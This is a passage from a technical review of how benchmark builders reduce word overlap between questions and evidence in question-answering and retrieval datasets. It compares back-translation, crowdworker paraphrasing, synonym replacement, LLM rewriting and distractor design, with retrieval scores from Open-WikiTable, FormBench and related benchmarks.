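| 0.4 to 0.6 | 33 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 56 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 86 | 0.35 |

Sentence pairs scored as more likely to have the same meaning also shared more wording. Part of this pattern comes from faulty data, since many of the lowest-scoring pairs combined sentences that were never translations of each other. The score may also favour shared words. Even in the highest range, about two-thirds of the three-word sequences differed, so accurate paraphrases can still change much of the wording.

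Radliński and colleagues' experiment is closer to a direct test because it compares several translation systems on Reddit comments. Each system used ten pivot languages, though the lists differed slightly. Jaccard dissimilarity is 1 minus Jaccard overlap, so a higher value means more rewording. The last column compares vectors for the original and the paraphrase.

| Method | Jaccard dissimilarity | Similarity of meaning |
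|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Back-translation, GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Back-translation, MarianMT | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Direct paraphrasing, GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Direct paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Among the back-translations, the systems that preserved meaning best also reworded least. GPT-4-turbo's output averaged 21 words, compared with 13 in the original comments, and had little to do with them. This looks like a fault in the procedure, but Radliński and colleagues don't explain it.

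Back-translation with MarianMT, a family of freely available translation models, changed about the same share of the words as direct paraphrasing, which means instructing a language model to reword the text. But the direct paraphrases stayed much closer to the original meaning. Back-translation with a weaker system is therefore a poor way to get more rewording, at least for informal comments like these.

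Perełkiewicz and colleagues found an even larger difference in wording on Quora questions, with a BLEU of 0.88 for back-translation and 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini. BLEU was 0.37 between an original and other Quora questions that people had marked as having the same meaning, so GPT-4o-mini changed the wording about as much as different people do when they ask the same thing. These figures are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 0.55, because Perełkiewicz and colleagues scored each original against its five paraphrases together, which gives a higher BLEU than scoring one paraphrase at a time.

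Back-translation did better on similarity of meaning, with 0.94 against 0.83. To combine the two aims, Perełkiewicz and colleagues used a score that can be written as

3 / (2/S + 1/(1 − B))

where S is the similarity of meaning and B is the BLEU score between the original and the paraphrase. A near-copy with S = 0.95 and B = 0.90 scores only 0.25, while a thorough rewording with S = 0.80 and B = 0.20 scores 0.80. For the best of the five paraphrases, the average was 0.71 with back-translation and 0.87 with GPT-4o-mini. This ranking depends on how much weight the formula gives to rewording, and a benchmark builder who can't check the answers might prefer the more cautious method.

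The similarity scores may also exaggerate how much meaning direct paraphrasing loses, because they tend to be higher for texts with similar words. The language models in both comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may preserve meaning better when they reword a question.

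## What did back-translation change in Open-WikiTable?

Kweon and colleagues back-translated every question in Open-WikiTable, a benchmark of 67,023 questions over 24,680 Wikipedia tables, and measured retrieval before and after. The rewording removed some word matches between questions and tables, but an earlier step in building the benchmark had added many more by putting each table's title into its questions.

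### From a supplied table to a search

Kweon and colleagues wanted a benchmark in which a system has to find the right table and then combine several of its cells. Earlier benchmarks tested one skill or the other. NQ-Tables takes its questions from real Google searches, but every answer is a single cell, and 55% of the tables that hold the answers have only one row. WikiSQL and WikiTableQuestions include questions that require counting, comparing or sorting, but both supply the table.

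Open-WikiTable combines questions from WikiSQL and WikiTableQuestions. WikiTableQuestions has only 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables, but they are more complex than WikiSQL's, which started from templates. Every question in Open-WikiTable comes with both a written answer and an SQL query.

A question written for a known table often contains too little information to find that table. "How many weeks are there?" makes sense next to the New England Patriots' 1985 schedule, but it could refer to many other tables. Kweon and colleagues therefore decontextualized the questions by adding the details needed to identify the table.

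Kweon and colleagues took these details from the title of the Wikipedia page, the section title and the table's caption. For 6,609 tables, the descriptions were missing or too vague, so they wrote new ones from the Wikipedia articles. GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, then added the description to each question, with instructions to keep the question's form and add the description only as an adverbial phrase. They accepted a rewritten question only if it preserved the added description and every column name and cell value in the original question. Otherwise, GPT-J generated another version.

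This rule preserves the meaning, but it also guarantees overlap between question and table. The WikiSQL questions already repeated column names and cell values, and now they repeated the title too. Since every table has a distinct description, the added words are almost enough to identify the table.

One of the original questions is "How many stories is the torre reforma building?" GPT-J added "from the list of tallest buildings in Mexico's Under construction", which joins a page title to a section title. Google Translate then translated the question into German and back. The resulting question begins "From the list of tallest buildings under construction in Mexico" and ends "how many floors does the Torre Reforma building have?"

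The only important change is from "stories" to "floors", probably because the German "Stockwerke" can mean either. If the table has a column called "Stories", as the original question suggests, the paraphrase no longer contains the column's name. But "Torre Reforma" still points to the row, and "tallest", "buildings", "construction" and "Mexico" still point to the table. Of the 19 words in the paraphrase, 16 also occur in GPT-J's version, if "Mexico's" counts as "Mexico".

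### How far the wording moved

Average BLEU between question and table fell from 0.0728 to 0.0656, or about 10%. Kweon and colleagues don't specify the score's direction, its smoothing, or whether the table text included the title. If the title was left out, BLEU didn't count the words that GPT-J had added.

Back-translation also corrected capitalization, turning "torre reforma" into "Torre Reforma" and "mahdi ali" into "Mahdi Ali". It is unknown whether the score was case-sensitive. If it was, these corrections may have created new matches with the table and hidden some of the rewording.

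Kweon and colleagues report, as a further sign of change, that the variance of the word distribution in the questions rose from 230,000 to 310,000. They don't define this measure. If it is the variance of how often each word occurs, a rise means the questions use words more unevenly, not necessarily that they use a wider variety. For example, the variance is 0 if two words occur five times each, and 16 if one occurs nine times and the other once.

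The figures are about the right size for this reading. With 67,023 questions of about 18 words each, "the" could easily occur 100,000 times. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that alone would contribute 200,000. The rise would then fit back-translation's tendency to replace rarer words with common ones.

The paper's appendix shows nine questions at every step. In eight of them, every name and year from the title stayed the same, including "2007 Jacksonville Jaguars draft history" and "Dancing on Ice (series 5)". In the ninth, "Italy" became "Italian". Most of the changes were to smaller words and word order. "Place 1" became "1st place", "Round one" became "first round", and "average finish of 16.5" became "16.5 average finish". These examples were selected rather than randomly sampled, but they are consistent with what back-translation does elsewhere.

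### Retrieval before and after

For the retrieval tests, Kweon and colleagues split long tables into pieces of about 100 words, 54,282 in total, and attached the table's description to each. If a table was split, the retriever had to find every piece relevant to the answer. They compared BM25 with two dense retrievers. Both used BERT for the questions, but for the tables one used BERT and the other used TAPAS, a related model designed for tables.

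The table gives top-k accuracy on the 6,602 validation questions. The last two columns compare the paraphrased questions with the decontextualized ones. At k = 5, BERT's misses (questions for which the retriever failed) rose from 8.4% of the decontextualized questions to 10.5% of the paraphrased ones, an increase of a quarter.

| Retriever | k | Original | Decontextualized | Paraphrased | Points lost | Increase in misses |
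|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 5 | 6.6 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 3.3 | 6% |
| BM25 | 10 | 8.0 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 4.0 | 8% |
| BM25 | 20 | 10.3 | 59.7 | 56.1 | 3.6 | 9% |
| BERT | 5 | 25.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 2.1 | 25% |
| BERT | 10 | 34.1 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| BERT | 20 | 45.1 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 0.5 | 23% |
| TAPAS | 5 | 19.4 | 88.2 | 84.0 | 4.2 | 36% |
| TAPAS | 10 | 28.1 | 94.5 | 91.4 | 3.1 | 56% |
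| TAPAS | 20 | 38.5 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 1.7 | 63% |

The original questions shared many words with their tables, but BM25 found the right table in its first five results for only 6.6% of the questions. The shared words were column names and cell values, which can appear in many tables. Decontextualization added the title words that identify a specific table.

Back-translation reversed little of the gain from decontextualization. At k = 5, decontextualization raised BM25's score by 38.9 points, and back-translation then lowered it by 3.3, or about 8% of the gain. BERT lost 3% of its gain and TAPAS 6%.

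Kweon and colleagues conclude that BM25 had the largest drop, and that the smaller drops of the dense retrievers show they are robust to different wording. In percentage points, BM25 did drop the most at k = 10 and k = 20, but TAPAS dropped more at k = 5. If the drop is measured as the relative increase in missed tables, the order reverses at every k, because BM25 already missed so many tables before back-translation.

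Neither measure shows which retriever depends more on shared words. Points show how many questions the rewording affected, but the dense retrievers may have lost few because the title put the right table so far ahead that one changed word couldn't alter the ranking. The increase in misses exaggerates small changes when there are few misses initially. A better test would check which words had changed in the questions each retriever lost.

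Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Kweon and colleagues report no significance tests. With 6,602 questions, BM25's loss of 3.3 points is too large to be sampling error. But TAPAS lost only 0.9 points more than BM25 at k = 5, and the margin of error on that difference is roughly 2 points either way if the two versions are treated as independent samples. The true margin is probably smaller, because both versions contain the same questions.

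The claim about robustness also depends on how the dense retrievers were trained. Open-WikiTable doesn't report whether a new retriever was trained for each version of the questions. If so, the small losses show that a retriever can learn the style of back-translated questions, but not that it can handle unfamiliar wording.

BM25 matches only words, so its losses must come from words that changed. These losses are the clearest evidence that back-translation removed useful matches. But they were small, and BM25 kept more than nine-tenths of its accuracy at every k. This is hard to reconcile with Kweon and colleagues' suggestion that retrieval now requires "advanced semantic understanding".

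### Questions that changed their meaning

Kweon and colleagues reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen questions themselves. To pass, a question had to keep the intent of the original through every step, and the paraphrase had to keep all the information that decontextualization had added. 7.9% failed. They attribute 70% of the failures to ambiguity in the original question, 15% to decontextualization and 15% to paraphrasing, so paraphrasing accounted for failures in about 1.2% of the questions reviewed.

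Open-WikiTable gives an example of a paraphrasing error in which the original question is "Which Bask has an Indoor track of 0, and a Swimming of 5?" The table lists championships won by university sports teams, and "Bask" looks like a shortened heading for basketball. After back-translation, the question begins "Which pool has an indoor stretch of 0 and a swim of 5". The system did not have the table as context for "Bask", and the other sports in the question may have made "pool" a more likely translation.

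Back-translation usually made ambiguous questions worse. For example, the question "Name the 2005 with 2007 of sf" is based on a table of results for the tennis player Alicia Molik, where "sf" presumably means semi-final. Its paraphrase begins "Do you name the 2005s with 2007 doubles names from sf".

The true error rate may be higher than 1.2%, because the paraphrase also changes the question's meaning in one of the nine ordinary examples in the appendix. The original question is "If the population is 2188, what was the median household income?" GPT-J added "in Ohio locations ranked by per capita income", making it about a place in Ohio with 2,188 inhabitants. The paraphrase begins "If Ohio's population is 2,188 ranked by per capita income", which makes 2,188 the population of the whole state. In another example, the "Shopping section" of a list of Italian television channels became "the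 Italian shopping area".

A retriever could still find the Ohio table, since "Ohio" and "per capita income" are both in the question, and a person who knows the table could guess what the question means. That may be why the reviewers let such cases pass, and why their error rate is much lower than the one Zhang and colleagues found for SQuAD 2.0, where back-translation changed the meaning of 12 in 100 questions. The two groups also used different questions and translation systems, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

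The test set contains only questions that passed the review. The training and validation sets were not cleaned this way, and the retrieval scores come from the validation set. An error rate of around 1.2% is small compared with BM25's loss of 3 to 4 points, but it exceeds BERT's losses at k = 10 and k = 20. Some of the apparent effect of rewording on BERT could therefore come from questions that no longer describe their table correctly.

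### Why "jump" is a problem for SQL

Back-translation may have made more difference after retrieval. Kweon and colleagues tested two kinds of reader. One writes the answer directly, and the other, called a parser, writes an SQL query that a database program runs on the table.

A parser usually sees only the column names, because the question itself supplies the cell value for the query. In Open-WikiTable, the question often words that value differently from the cell. One question asks for a form of a Gothic verb "meaning to jump", but the cell contains "to leap". SQL's ordinary equality test compares strings character by character, so a query for "to jump" finds nothing, even if the parser has chosen the right table, columns and operation. The parser can get the correct value, "to leap", only from the table.

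A change of format can have the same effect. Another question gives a date as "December 4, 1941", while the cell has "4 December 1941". A parser that copies the date from the question gets an empty result, even though matching the two dates requires no knowledge of synonyms.

Kweon and colleagues therefore gave the parser the contents of the tables as well as the column names. Both readers used T5-base, a language model from 2019, and received the pieces that the BERT retriever had found. Their exact match on the test set was:

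| Pieces retrieved | Direct reader | SQL parser |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| 10 | 64.5 | 67.1 |
| 20 | 65.2 | 67.9 |

When it returned 20 pieces, the retriever found what was needed for 97.3% of the validation questions, so most of the remaining errors came from reading the tables rather than finding them. For tables that fitted into one piece, the parser correctly answered 82.8% of questions whose answer is a single cell, but only 51.2% of harder questions, against 62.9% for the direct reader. Kweon and colleagues think the parser saw too few complex queries in training, since most of the questions come from WikiSQL.

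None of this shows how much harder back-translation made the task. Kweon and colleagues don't report how many cell values changed or what either reader scored on the decontextualized questions before paraphrasing. They also give no score for a parser without access to the cells, so it's unclear how often copying from the question still works.

### What retrievers score now

Later results suggest that finding the right table is nearly solved on Open-WikiTable. In *BIRDIE*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several retrievers on Open-WikiTable and NQ-Tables. OpenDTR is a dense retriever that uses TAPAS for both questions and tables. Solo retrieves candidates and then reranks them with a second model. BIRDIE is a language model trained to produce the right table's ID number directly from the question.

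| Retriever | Open-WikiTable, top 1 | Open-WikiTable, top 5 | NQ-Tables, top 1 | NQ-Tables, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 49.9 | 75.4 | 17.3 | 31.1 |
| DPR | 64.3 | 87.6 | 23.2 | 51.3 |
| OpenDTR | 90.9 | 98.9 | 37.4 | 64.3 |
| Solo | 94.7 | 96.6 | 41.9 | 70.5 |
| BIRDIE | 97.2 | 99.1 | 46.6 | 73.2 |

Guo and colleagues give two reasons for the high scores on Open-WikiTable. The questions contain detailed information from the table's title, and 24,634 of the 24,680 tables (99.8%) have a unique title. In NQ-Tables, many tables have the same caption, and the questions average only nine words. NQ-Tables is also about seven times as large and contains more faulty data, so the titles can't account for the whole difference in scores. But the Open-WikiTable scores are for the back-translated questions, and the right table ranks first 97.2% of the time, so there is little sign that rewording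 made retrieval difficult.

BM25's top-5 accuracy is 75.4% in Guo and colleagues' experiment, compared with 42.2% in Kweon and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues counted whole tables on the test set, while Kweon and colleagues used 100-word pieces on the validation set and required a retriever to find every relevant piece. This can't fully explain the gap, because the BERT-based retrievers in the two studies had similar scores, 87.6% and 89.5%. The text preparation or BM25's settings probably differed too. Together, the differences between the experiments changed BM25's score ten times as much as back-translation did.

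Retrieval scores are far lower when a table's title doesn't distinguish it from similar tables. Tian and colleagues built groups of nearly identical tables and also collected 77 queries over 217 naturally occurring tables. For these queries, one dense retriever ranked a table from the right group first 94.8% of the time, but ranked the table with the answer first only 14.3% of the time. Open-WikiTable rarely tests the ability to tell such similar tables apart, because its builders gave each table a distinct description.

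### Systems that search more than once

Researchers still use Open-WikiTable to test complete question-answering systems. *OpenTab* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses BM25 as its retriever, partly because BM25 needs no training. A language model writes SQL for each table that BM25 finds, and the system then compares the queries with the question to choose which table to use. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and ten retrieved tables, it answered 56.5% of 2,000 validation questions correctly. *Chain-of-Query* (2025) uses the full test set to evaluate language models that work together to write SQL.

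In *OpenTable-R1*, Qiu (2025) gave a language model two tools: a search based on BM25+ (a variant of BM25) and a program that runs SQL. After seeing the results of one search, the model can search again with different words, so it may find a table that a single search would miss because of a paraphrase. It can also inspect a column before writing the final query, which gives it a way to find that the cell contains "to leap".

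Untrained models varied in how well they used these tools. On a random sample of 1,024 test questions, exact match was 12.0% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 41.0% for Qwen3-8B and 58.2% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-4B tended to repeat similar searches until it ran out of space, and it averaged 53 turns per question.

Qiu then trained the smallest model on Open-WikiTable's training questions in two stages. The first used the 31,959 questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, and raised exact match to 72.1%. The second used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on the remaining questions. The final score was 86.2%, with an average of seven turns.

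This is well above the 67.9% that Kweon and colleagues' parser scored, and the system's search tool only matches words. Qiu doesn't report how often the search found the right table or what queries the model used, so the result doesn't show whether the model learned to find synonyms or just to search for the title in the question.

### Natural wording, unnatural knowledge

Liang, Chang and Fan (2025) write in *Improving Table Retrieval with Question Generation from Partial Tables* that Open-WikiTable has "more natural question expressions" than its two predecessors, though they test their own method on other benchmarks. Some of the paraphrases do read more naturally. For example, "How many numbers of dances for place 1" became "How many dances for 1st place".

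But a question can sound natural and still contain information that only someone looking at the table would have. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, call such questions data-privileged. The signs include column headings, references to the table, and oddly specific values. One example asks for the nationality of the sprinter who ran 100 metres in 9.91 seconds at the 2009 World Championship. The time is public, but few people would know it without knowing who ran it.

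Open-WikiTable is one of the 15 benchmarks Gomm and colleagues examined, and its printed examples include questions with details that they argue give a system an unrealistically strong link to the right table. One asks about the racing driver Chad Little and "a 16.5 average finish". Another mentions "the list of tallest buildings", which refers to a Wikipedia page. Back-translation can reword such details, but it is meant to preserve their information, and any paraphrase that lost what decontextualization had added was rejected in Kweon and colleagues' review.

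The added details don't always make a question precise, either. Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026), in *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, had GPT-5 judge up to 500 questions from each of 18 benchmarks. In 16 of them, including Open-WikiTable, it judged that more than half of the questions allowed more than one interpretation. Kweon and colleagues had blamed ambiguous originals for failures in only about 5.5% of the questions they reviewed, so the two groups must have applied very different standards. Open-WikiTable accepts only one answer per question, so a system can lose points for a reasonable interpretation that the benchmark's builders did not intend.

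## What other methods reduce the shortcut, and how far do they go?

BM25 lost less than a tenth of its accuracy on Open-WikiTable after back-translation. Other methods remove more overlap, by rewording questions specifically to reduce it or by writing new questions under rules against copying. A benchmark builder can also keep the questions unchanged and give the wrong answers or passages the same words as the right one, so that matching words no longer helps tell them apart.

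### Asking people to use different words

For *SelQA*, Jurczyk, Zhai and Choi (2016) paid crowdworkers to write 3,954 questions about sections of Wikipedia articles. Workers then saw each question with the sentences that answered it and had to paraphrase the question "using different terms". On average, the answer sentences contained 45% of a question's words before the rewording and 38% afterwards. Each paraphrase took 41 seconds and cost 8 cents.

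A drop of seven points is modest, but it may have been about enough to match the overlap in real queries. In WikiQA, a benchmark of real Bing queries, the answer sentences contain 39% of a question's words. But by a second measure, which also accounts for answer length, the paraphrases still had more overlap than WikiQA's questions (24% against 15%).

One question about the television series *Criminal Minds* changed from "How was the premiere reviewed?" to "How were the initial reviews?" The answer is in a sentence that begins "The premiere episode was met with mixed reviews". The paraphrase drops "premiere" but adds an exact match for "reviews". People who paraphrase questions can therefore add overlap by accident, as a translation system can.

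One question about *Criminal Minds* did not name the series, so readers could not tell which series it meant without seeing the section. To find such questions, Jurczyk and colleagues entered every question into a search engine and flagged it if the right section was not among the first five results. Workers reviewed the 1,338 flagged questions and rewrote 737 of them, restoring the series name in the *Criminal Minds* question. Because the search engine matches words, however, it is more likely to flag a question that shares few words with its section, even if the question is clear.

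Four neural models of the time then ranked the sentences of a section by how well they answered the question. They were scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. On a scale from 0 to 100, they scored 86 to 90 on the original questions and 4 to 5 points lower on the paraphrases.

In a harder test, the candidate sentences came from five sections that the search engine had returned. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two models that received a count of shared words as an input, from 46.2% to 31.5% and from 55.1% to 38.5%. A model without that input fell only from 44.4% to 42.2%. This suggests that the paraphrases mainly hurt models given the count, although in the first test the models lost about the same amount with or without it.

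### Replacing shared words with synonyms

Shinoda and colleagues automated the rewording with WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each question in SQuAD's training set, their program follows three steps:

1. List the words that the question shares with the passage.
2. Replace each of them, except stop words, with a randomly chosen synonym from WordNet.
3. Keep the new question if its overlap is lower than before, and discard it otherwise.

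The program changed "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" to "What is heterodoxy mainly at odds with?", but it also changed "How many documents remain classified?" to the ungrammatical "How many text file remain classified?" Because it ignores context, it can also insert a synonym that changes the meaning. Shinoda and colleagues used the 70,000 new questions only for training, where a few bad ones do little harm.

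The table gives exact-match scores on SQuAD test questions with low and high overlap. The last row is for InfoHCVAE, a neural question generator whose 824,000 questions have more overlap than SQuAD's questions.

| Training data | BERT-base, low | BERT-base, high | BERT-large, low | BERT-large, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 70.9 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| SQuAD and synonym questions | 73.6 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
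| SQuAD and InfoHCVAE questions | 73.5 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 78.0 |

The synonym questions raised BERT-base's score on low-overlap questions by 2.7 points, or about 22 of roughly 800 questions. The InfoHCVAE questions raised it by nearly as much, so this result alone doesn't show that lower overlap was the reason. The development set gives better evidence, because there the synonym questions raised both models' low-overlap scores, by 1.2 and 2.7 points, while the InfoHCVAE questions lowered them slightly.

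BERT-large's gain came with a loss of 1.4 points on high-overlap test questions. These make up more than 90% of the test set, so its overall score fell from 79.2 to 78.0. The overall score alone would suggest that the method had failed.

### Rewording until the overlap falls

A language model can reword a question repeatedly until the overlap falls to a target. *FormBench*, the patent-search benchmark, provides the most detailed test of this approach. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its queries from the passages, and GPT-4o, a model from a different company, then rewrote 1,500 of them in up to three rounds. Each of these queries has four versions: the original, a single rewrite with no target, and versions with at most 75% and at most 50% of the original overlap. The overlap measure gives rare words more weight.

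Average overlap with the right passage fell from 0.687 in the first version to 0.264 in the last. The table shows nDCG@10 for retrieval from a collection of about a million passages. "Trained" retrievers were trained further on other queries from the same benchmark.

| Retriever | Original | One rewrite | At most 75% | At most 50% | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.135 | 0.085 | −77% |
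| Nomic | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.096 | 0.073 | −52% |
| GTE-large | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.117 | −45% |
| Qwen3-Embed | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.155 | 0.123 | −48% |
| Nomic, trained | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.193 | −49% |
| GTE-large, trained | 0.369 | 0.338 | 0.257 | 0.211 | −43% |
| Qwen3-Embed, trained | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.267 | 0.216 | −48% |
| OpenAI-3-large | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.006 | −33% |

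A single rewrite lowered BM25's score by 22% and the scores of six neural retrievers by 7% to 10%. These figures exclude OpenAI's retriever, which scored so close to zero throughout that its percentage means little. Most of the drop came later, when GPT-4o had to meet a target. By the last version, BM25 had fallen from third place to sixth, and the best retriever scored 2.5 times as high as BM25, up from 1.1 times.

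*FormBench* attributes the neural retrievers' similar losses to an effect that the rewritten queries have on all retrievers, and BM25's additional loss to its reliance on exact words. The neural retrievers kept an average of about 52% of their scores, while BM25 kept 23%. On this interpretation, losing exact matches removed more than half of the score BM25 would otherwise have kept.

Performance may have dropped for all the retrievers because neural retrievers also depend on shared words, or because the rewritten queries lost information that every retriever needs. Nobody has independently checked whether the rewritten queries kept their meaning, so these explanations can't be separated yet.

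Such losses are likely in technical text. One query in the benchmark asks about compounds inside "wax seeded latex polymers" that make paint more resistant to scuffs. "Wax seeded latex" has no everyday synonym. A vaguer phrase, such as "plastic particles with a waxy core", would share fewer words with the patent but could also describe other patents in the collection.

BM25 scored 0.508 on the quarter of the original queries with the most overlap and 0.192 on the quarter with the least. These queries weren't paraphrased, so the gap can't come from information lost in rewriting, though low-overlap queries may be harder for other reasons.

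Rewording has little effect if it leaves the important words in place. In *QO-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 restructured 90 questions but kept every name, date and event type. For the two systems that answered both versions, recall (the share of correct items they found) rose by 0.7 and 2.7 points, within the normal variation between runs.

### Writing questions under rules against copying

A benchmark builder can reject copied wording while the questions are being written, instead of repairing them afterwards. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote queries on 200 Wikipedia articles. A filter discarded any query that shared a four-word sequence with its evidence or had a ROUGE-L score above 0.35 against it. Gemma then paraphrased the rest, and the paraphrases had to pass the same filter. Of 2,306 queries, 1,945 survived. The final set has 951,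 chosen to balance four types of query.

Both tests depend on word order, so a query can pass while repeating many individual words. Suppose all 12 words of a query occur in a 60-word piece of evidence in the same order, but never four in a row. ROUGE-L precision is 12/12, recall is 12/60 and F1 is 0.33, just under the limit, although question–context lexical overlap is 1.

BM25 therefore gives a more useful check than the filter's own scores. It ranked a correct passage first for 36.3% of the filtered queries, compared with 22.7% of the questions that readers of research papers wrote for QASPER. Some of this gap may come from the size of the collections, since QASPER has 1,585 papers and therefore many more wrong passages that BM25 could rank first. Still, the filter doesn't seem to have removed the shortcut completely.

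One of the four types avoids the names that BM25 relies on most, for example by using "the commander" instead of the person's name. This removes a strong match, but the query may then fit several articles.

Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026), in *OBLIQ-Bench*, avoid copying the documents' wording by starting from something the documents don't state outright, such as the attitude that a tweet implies. A language model describes this property for each document and groups documents that share it. The model then writes a query for each group, avoiding the documents' distinctive vocabulary. This method doesn't paraphrase an existing question, so it can't change one's meaning, but the model may have misjudged the documents.

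This leaves very little for BM25 to match. *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that BM25's nDCG@10 is 0.000 for the tweets and 0.022 for a set of mathematics problems.

To test whether such low scores meant that the queries were impossible, Tchuindjo and colleagues added the relevant documents to a large pool of similar ones and had GPT-5.2 rank the pool. For the tweets, it scored 0.331, while the best search system they tested scored 0.141. The relevant tweets can therefore be recognized, even though search systems rarely find them. The check is not fully independent, because a related model, GPT-5, had decided which tweets were relevant. Still, FormBench's rewritten queries need a similar check.

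Abdalla and colleagues used similar instructions to write training queries for a dense retriever. They told a language model, Qwen3.6 27B, to avoid names, dates and distinctive phrases from the document. They found that it used names or years from the document in only 1.7% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the type of document.

Ordinary words were harder to keep out. The prompt for transcripts of US congressional hearings required queries with entirely different vocabulary from the passage, but 35.9% of the queries' content words still occurred in it. The figure was 10.2% for the queries that Tchuindjo and colleagues wrote about the same hearings, using a procedure that included an extra pass to remove identifying details. Overlap therefore needs to be measured afterwards, even when a model is told not to copy.

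### Giving wrong answers the same words

Another method leaves the question unchanged but adds a sentence to the passage that shares as many words with the question as the answer sentence does. For the earlier question "Who painted the lantern room green in 1904?", the passage might contain both "Ada Brill painted the lantern room green in 1904" and "Tom Reed painted the green lantern room white in 1904." Each sentence shares seven words with the question, so a program that counts shared words can't choose between them, but a reader who understands them can.

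*The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) aimed to reduce the shortcut through its instructions to question writers. The benchmark has 900 multiple-choice questions, each translated into 122 language variants. If the right answer repeated the passage word for word, at least some of the wrong answers had to as well. Writers also had to use their own words instead of copying whole phrases.

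One passage says that flying helped insects "find food and mates more efficiently", and that folding their wings gives them more "small places to hide from predators". The question is what increases when an insect can fold its wings back. The wrong answers "Food supply" and "Finding mates" each repeat a word from the passage, but the right answer, "Hiding spaces", repeats none.

Bandarkar and colleagues then looked for remaining shortcuts by measuring the overlap between passages, questions and answers, and discarded about 20% of the questions from the final round. In the remaining set, overlap did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.81). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had already used the same measures to remove questions.

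In a separate, more convincing test, a simple program that uses only which words occur, not their order, answered at most 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The same method reached 44% on MCTest.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tested word overlap on the multiple-choice questions in *QuALITY*, which are about articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Choosing the option with the largest share of its words in the article was correct 26.6% of the time, again close to the 25% expected from guessing. But an article this long contains most common words, so the rule would be poor at separating four options in any case.

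Pang and colleagues also tested whether people could find the answers by searching for words. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the article, then 5 seconds to answer. If most of them failed but readers with unlimited time answered correctly, the question counted as hard and its writer earned a bonus. About half of the 6,737 questions met this standard. The whole process cost $9.10 per question.

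These precautions did not remove every shortcut. The best model in the original study answered 43.3% of the questions without seeing the article, so the options must have contained clues. Misleading options make it harder to choose an answer by matching words, but matching words can still find the relevant part of the article. When the model also received the sentences that shared the most words with the question, its accuracy rose to 53.8%, compared with 55.4% when the dense retriever DPR chose the sentences.

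### Near-miss passages for retrievers

For a retriever, a wrong passage with similar vocabulary is the equivalent of a misleading answer option. *FormBench* has two collections of about a million passages each. Most of the wrong passages come from randomly chosen patents in one collection, and from the same broad field of chemistry as the right passage in the other. Both collections use the same queries, so differences in nDCG@10 come from the wrong passages alone.

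| Retriever | Random passages | Same field | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.467 | 0.375 | −20% |
| Qwen3-Embed | 0.265 | 0.232 | −13% |
| Qwen3-Embed, trained | 0.484 | 0.409 | −16% |
| OpenAI-3-large | 0.213 | 0.009 | −96% |

BM25 lost only slightly more than the trained version of Qwen3-Embed, and far less than OpenAI's retriever, so the near-misses did not hurt word matching in particular. This is probably because they resemble the right passage rather than the query. Even the wrong passages chosen for having many of the same ingredients and properties had an average overlap of only 0.282 with the query, compared with 0.687 for the right passage. Overlap would become useless only if the two numbers were about equal. Tian and colleagues' groups of nearly identical tables come closer to this, and most retrievers did no better than chance within them.

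Adding near-misses doesn't change the question, but it can make the relevance labels wrong. The same-field collection includes every other passage from the patent that contains the answer, and the benchmark labels them all irrelevant, even if one also answers the query.

The benchmark's checks cover only part of this risk. Four formulation scientists picked the intended passage in 93.1% of 72 judgements, but they chose from three passages each time, whereas a retriever searches about a million.

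### Overlap, cost and risk compared

The table sets the methods side by side. The measures of overlap differ, so the figures in the second column are not a ranking.

| Method | Effect on overlap | Cost | Risk to meaning or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' paraphrases | From 45% to 38% of question words | 8 cents and 41 seconds per question | Some questions become ambiguous |
| Synonym replacement | Lower for every question kept | Automatic, but needs existing questions | High, because it ignores context |
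| Rewriting to a target | From 0.687 to 0.264, weighted by rarity | Up to three rounds with a language model | Unknown, and probably high for technical terms |
| Filters and a paraphrase | No copied four-word sequences, but BM25 still ranks a correct passage first for 36% | Two steps with a language model, and about 16% of queries lost | Vague queries may fit several sources |
| Instructions not to copy | 4% to 36% of content words remain | Two steps with a language model | The model may misjudge the document |
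| Misleading answer options | Overlap stays, but word-matching rules score 27% to 28% where guessing gives 25% | $9.10 per question in one case, five rounds of professional work in the other | Low, because people check the answers |
| Near-miss passages | Overlap stays, and BM25 loses 20% | Automatic once the passages are sorted by topic | Some "wrong" passages may be right |

The methods that reduce the shortcut most at the lowest cost have the least evidence that the questions keep their meaning. People are still the most reliable check, but having them write every question is expensive. A language model could reword the questions and people could check a sample, as Kweon and colleagues did for back-translation.

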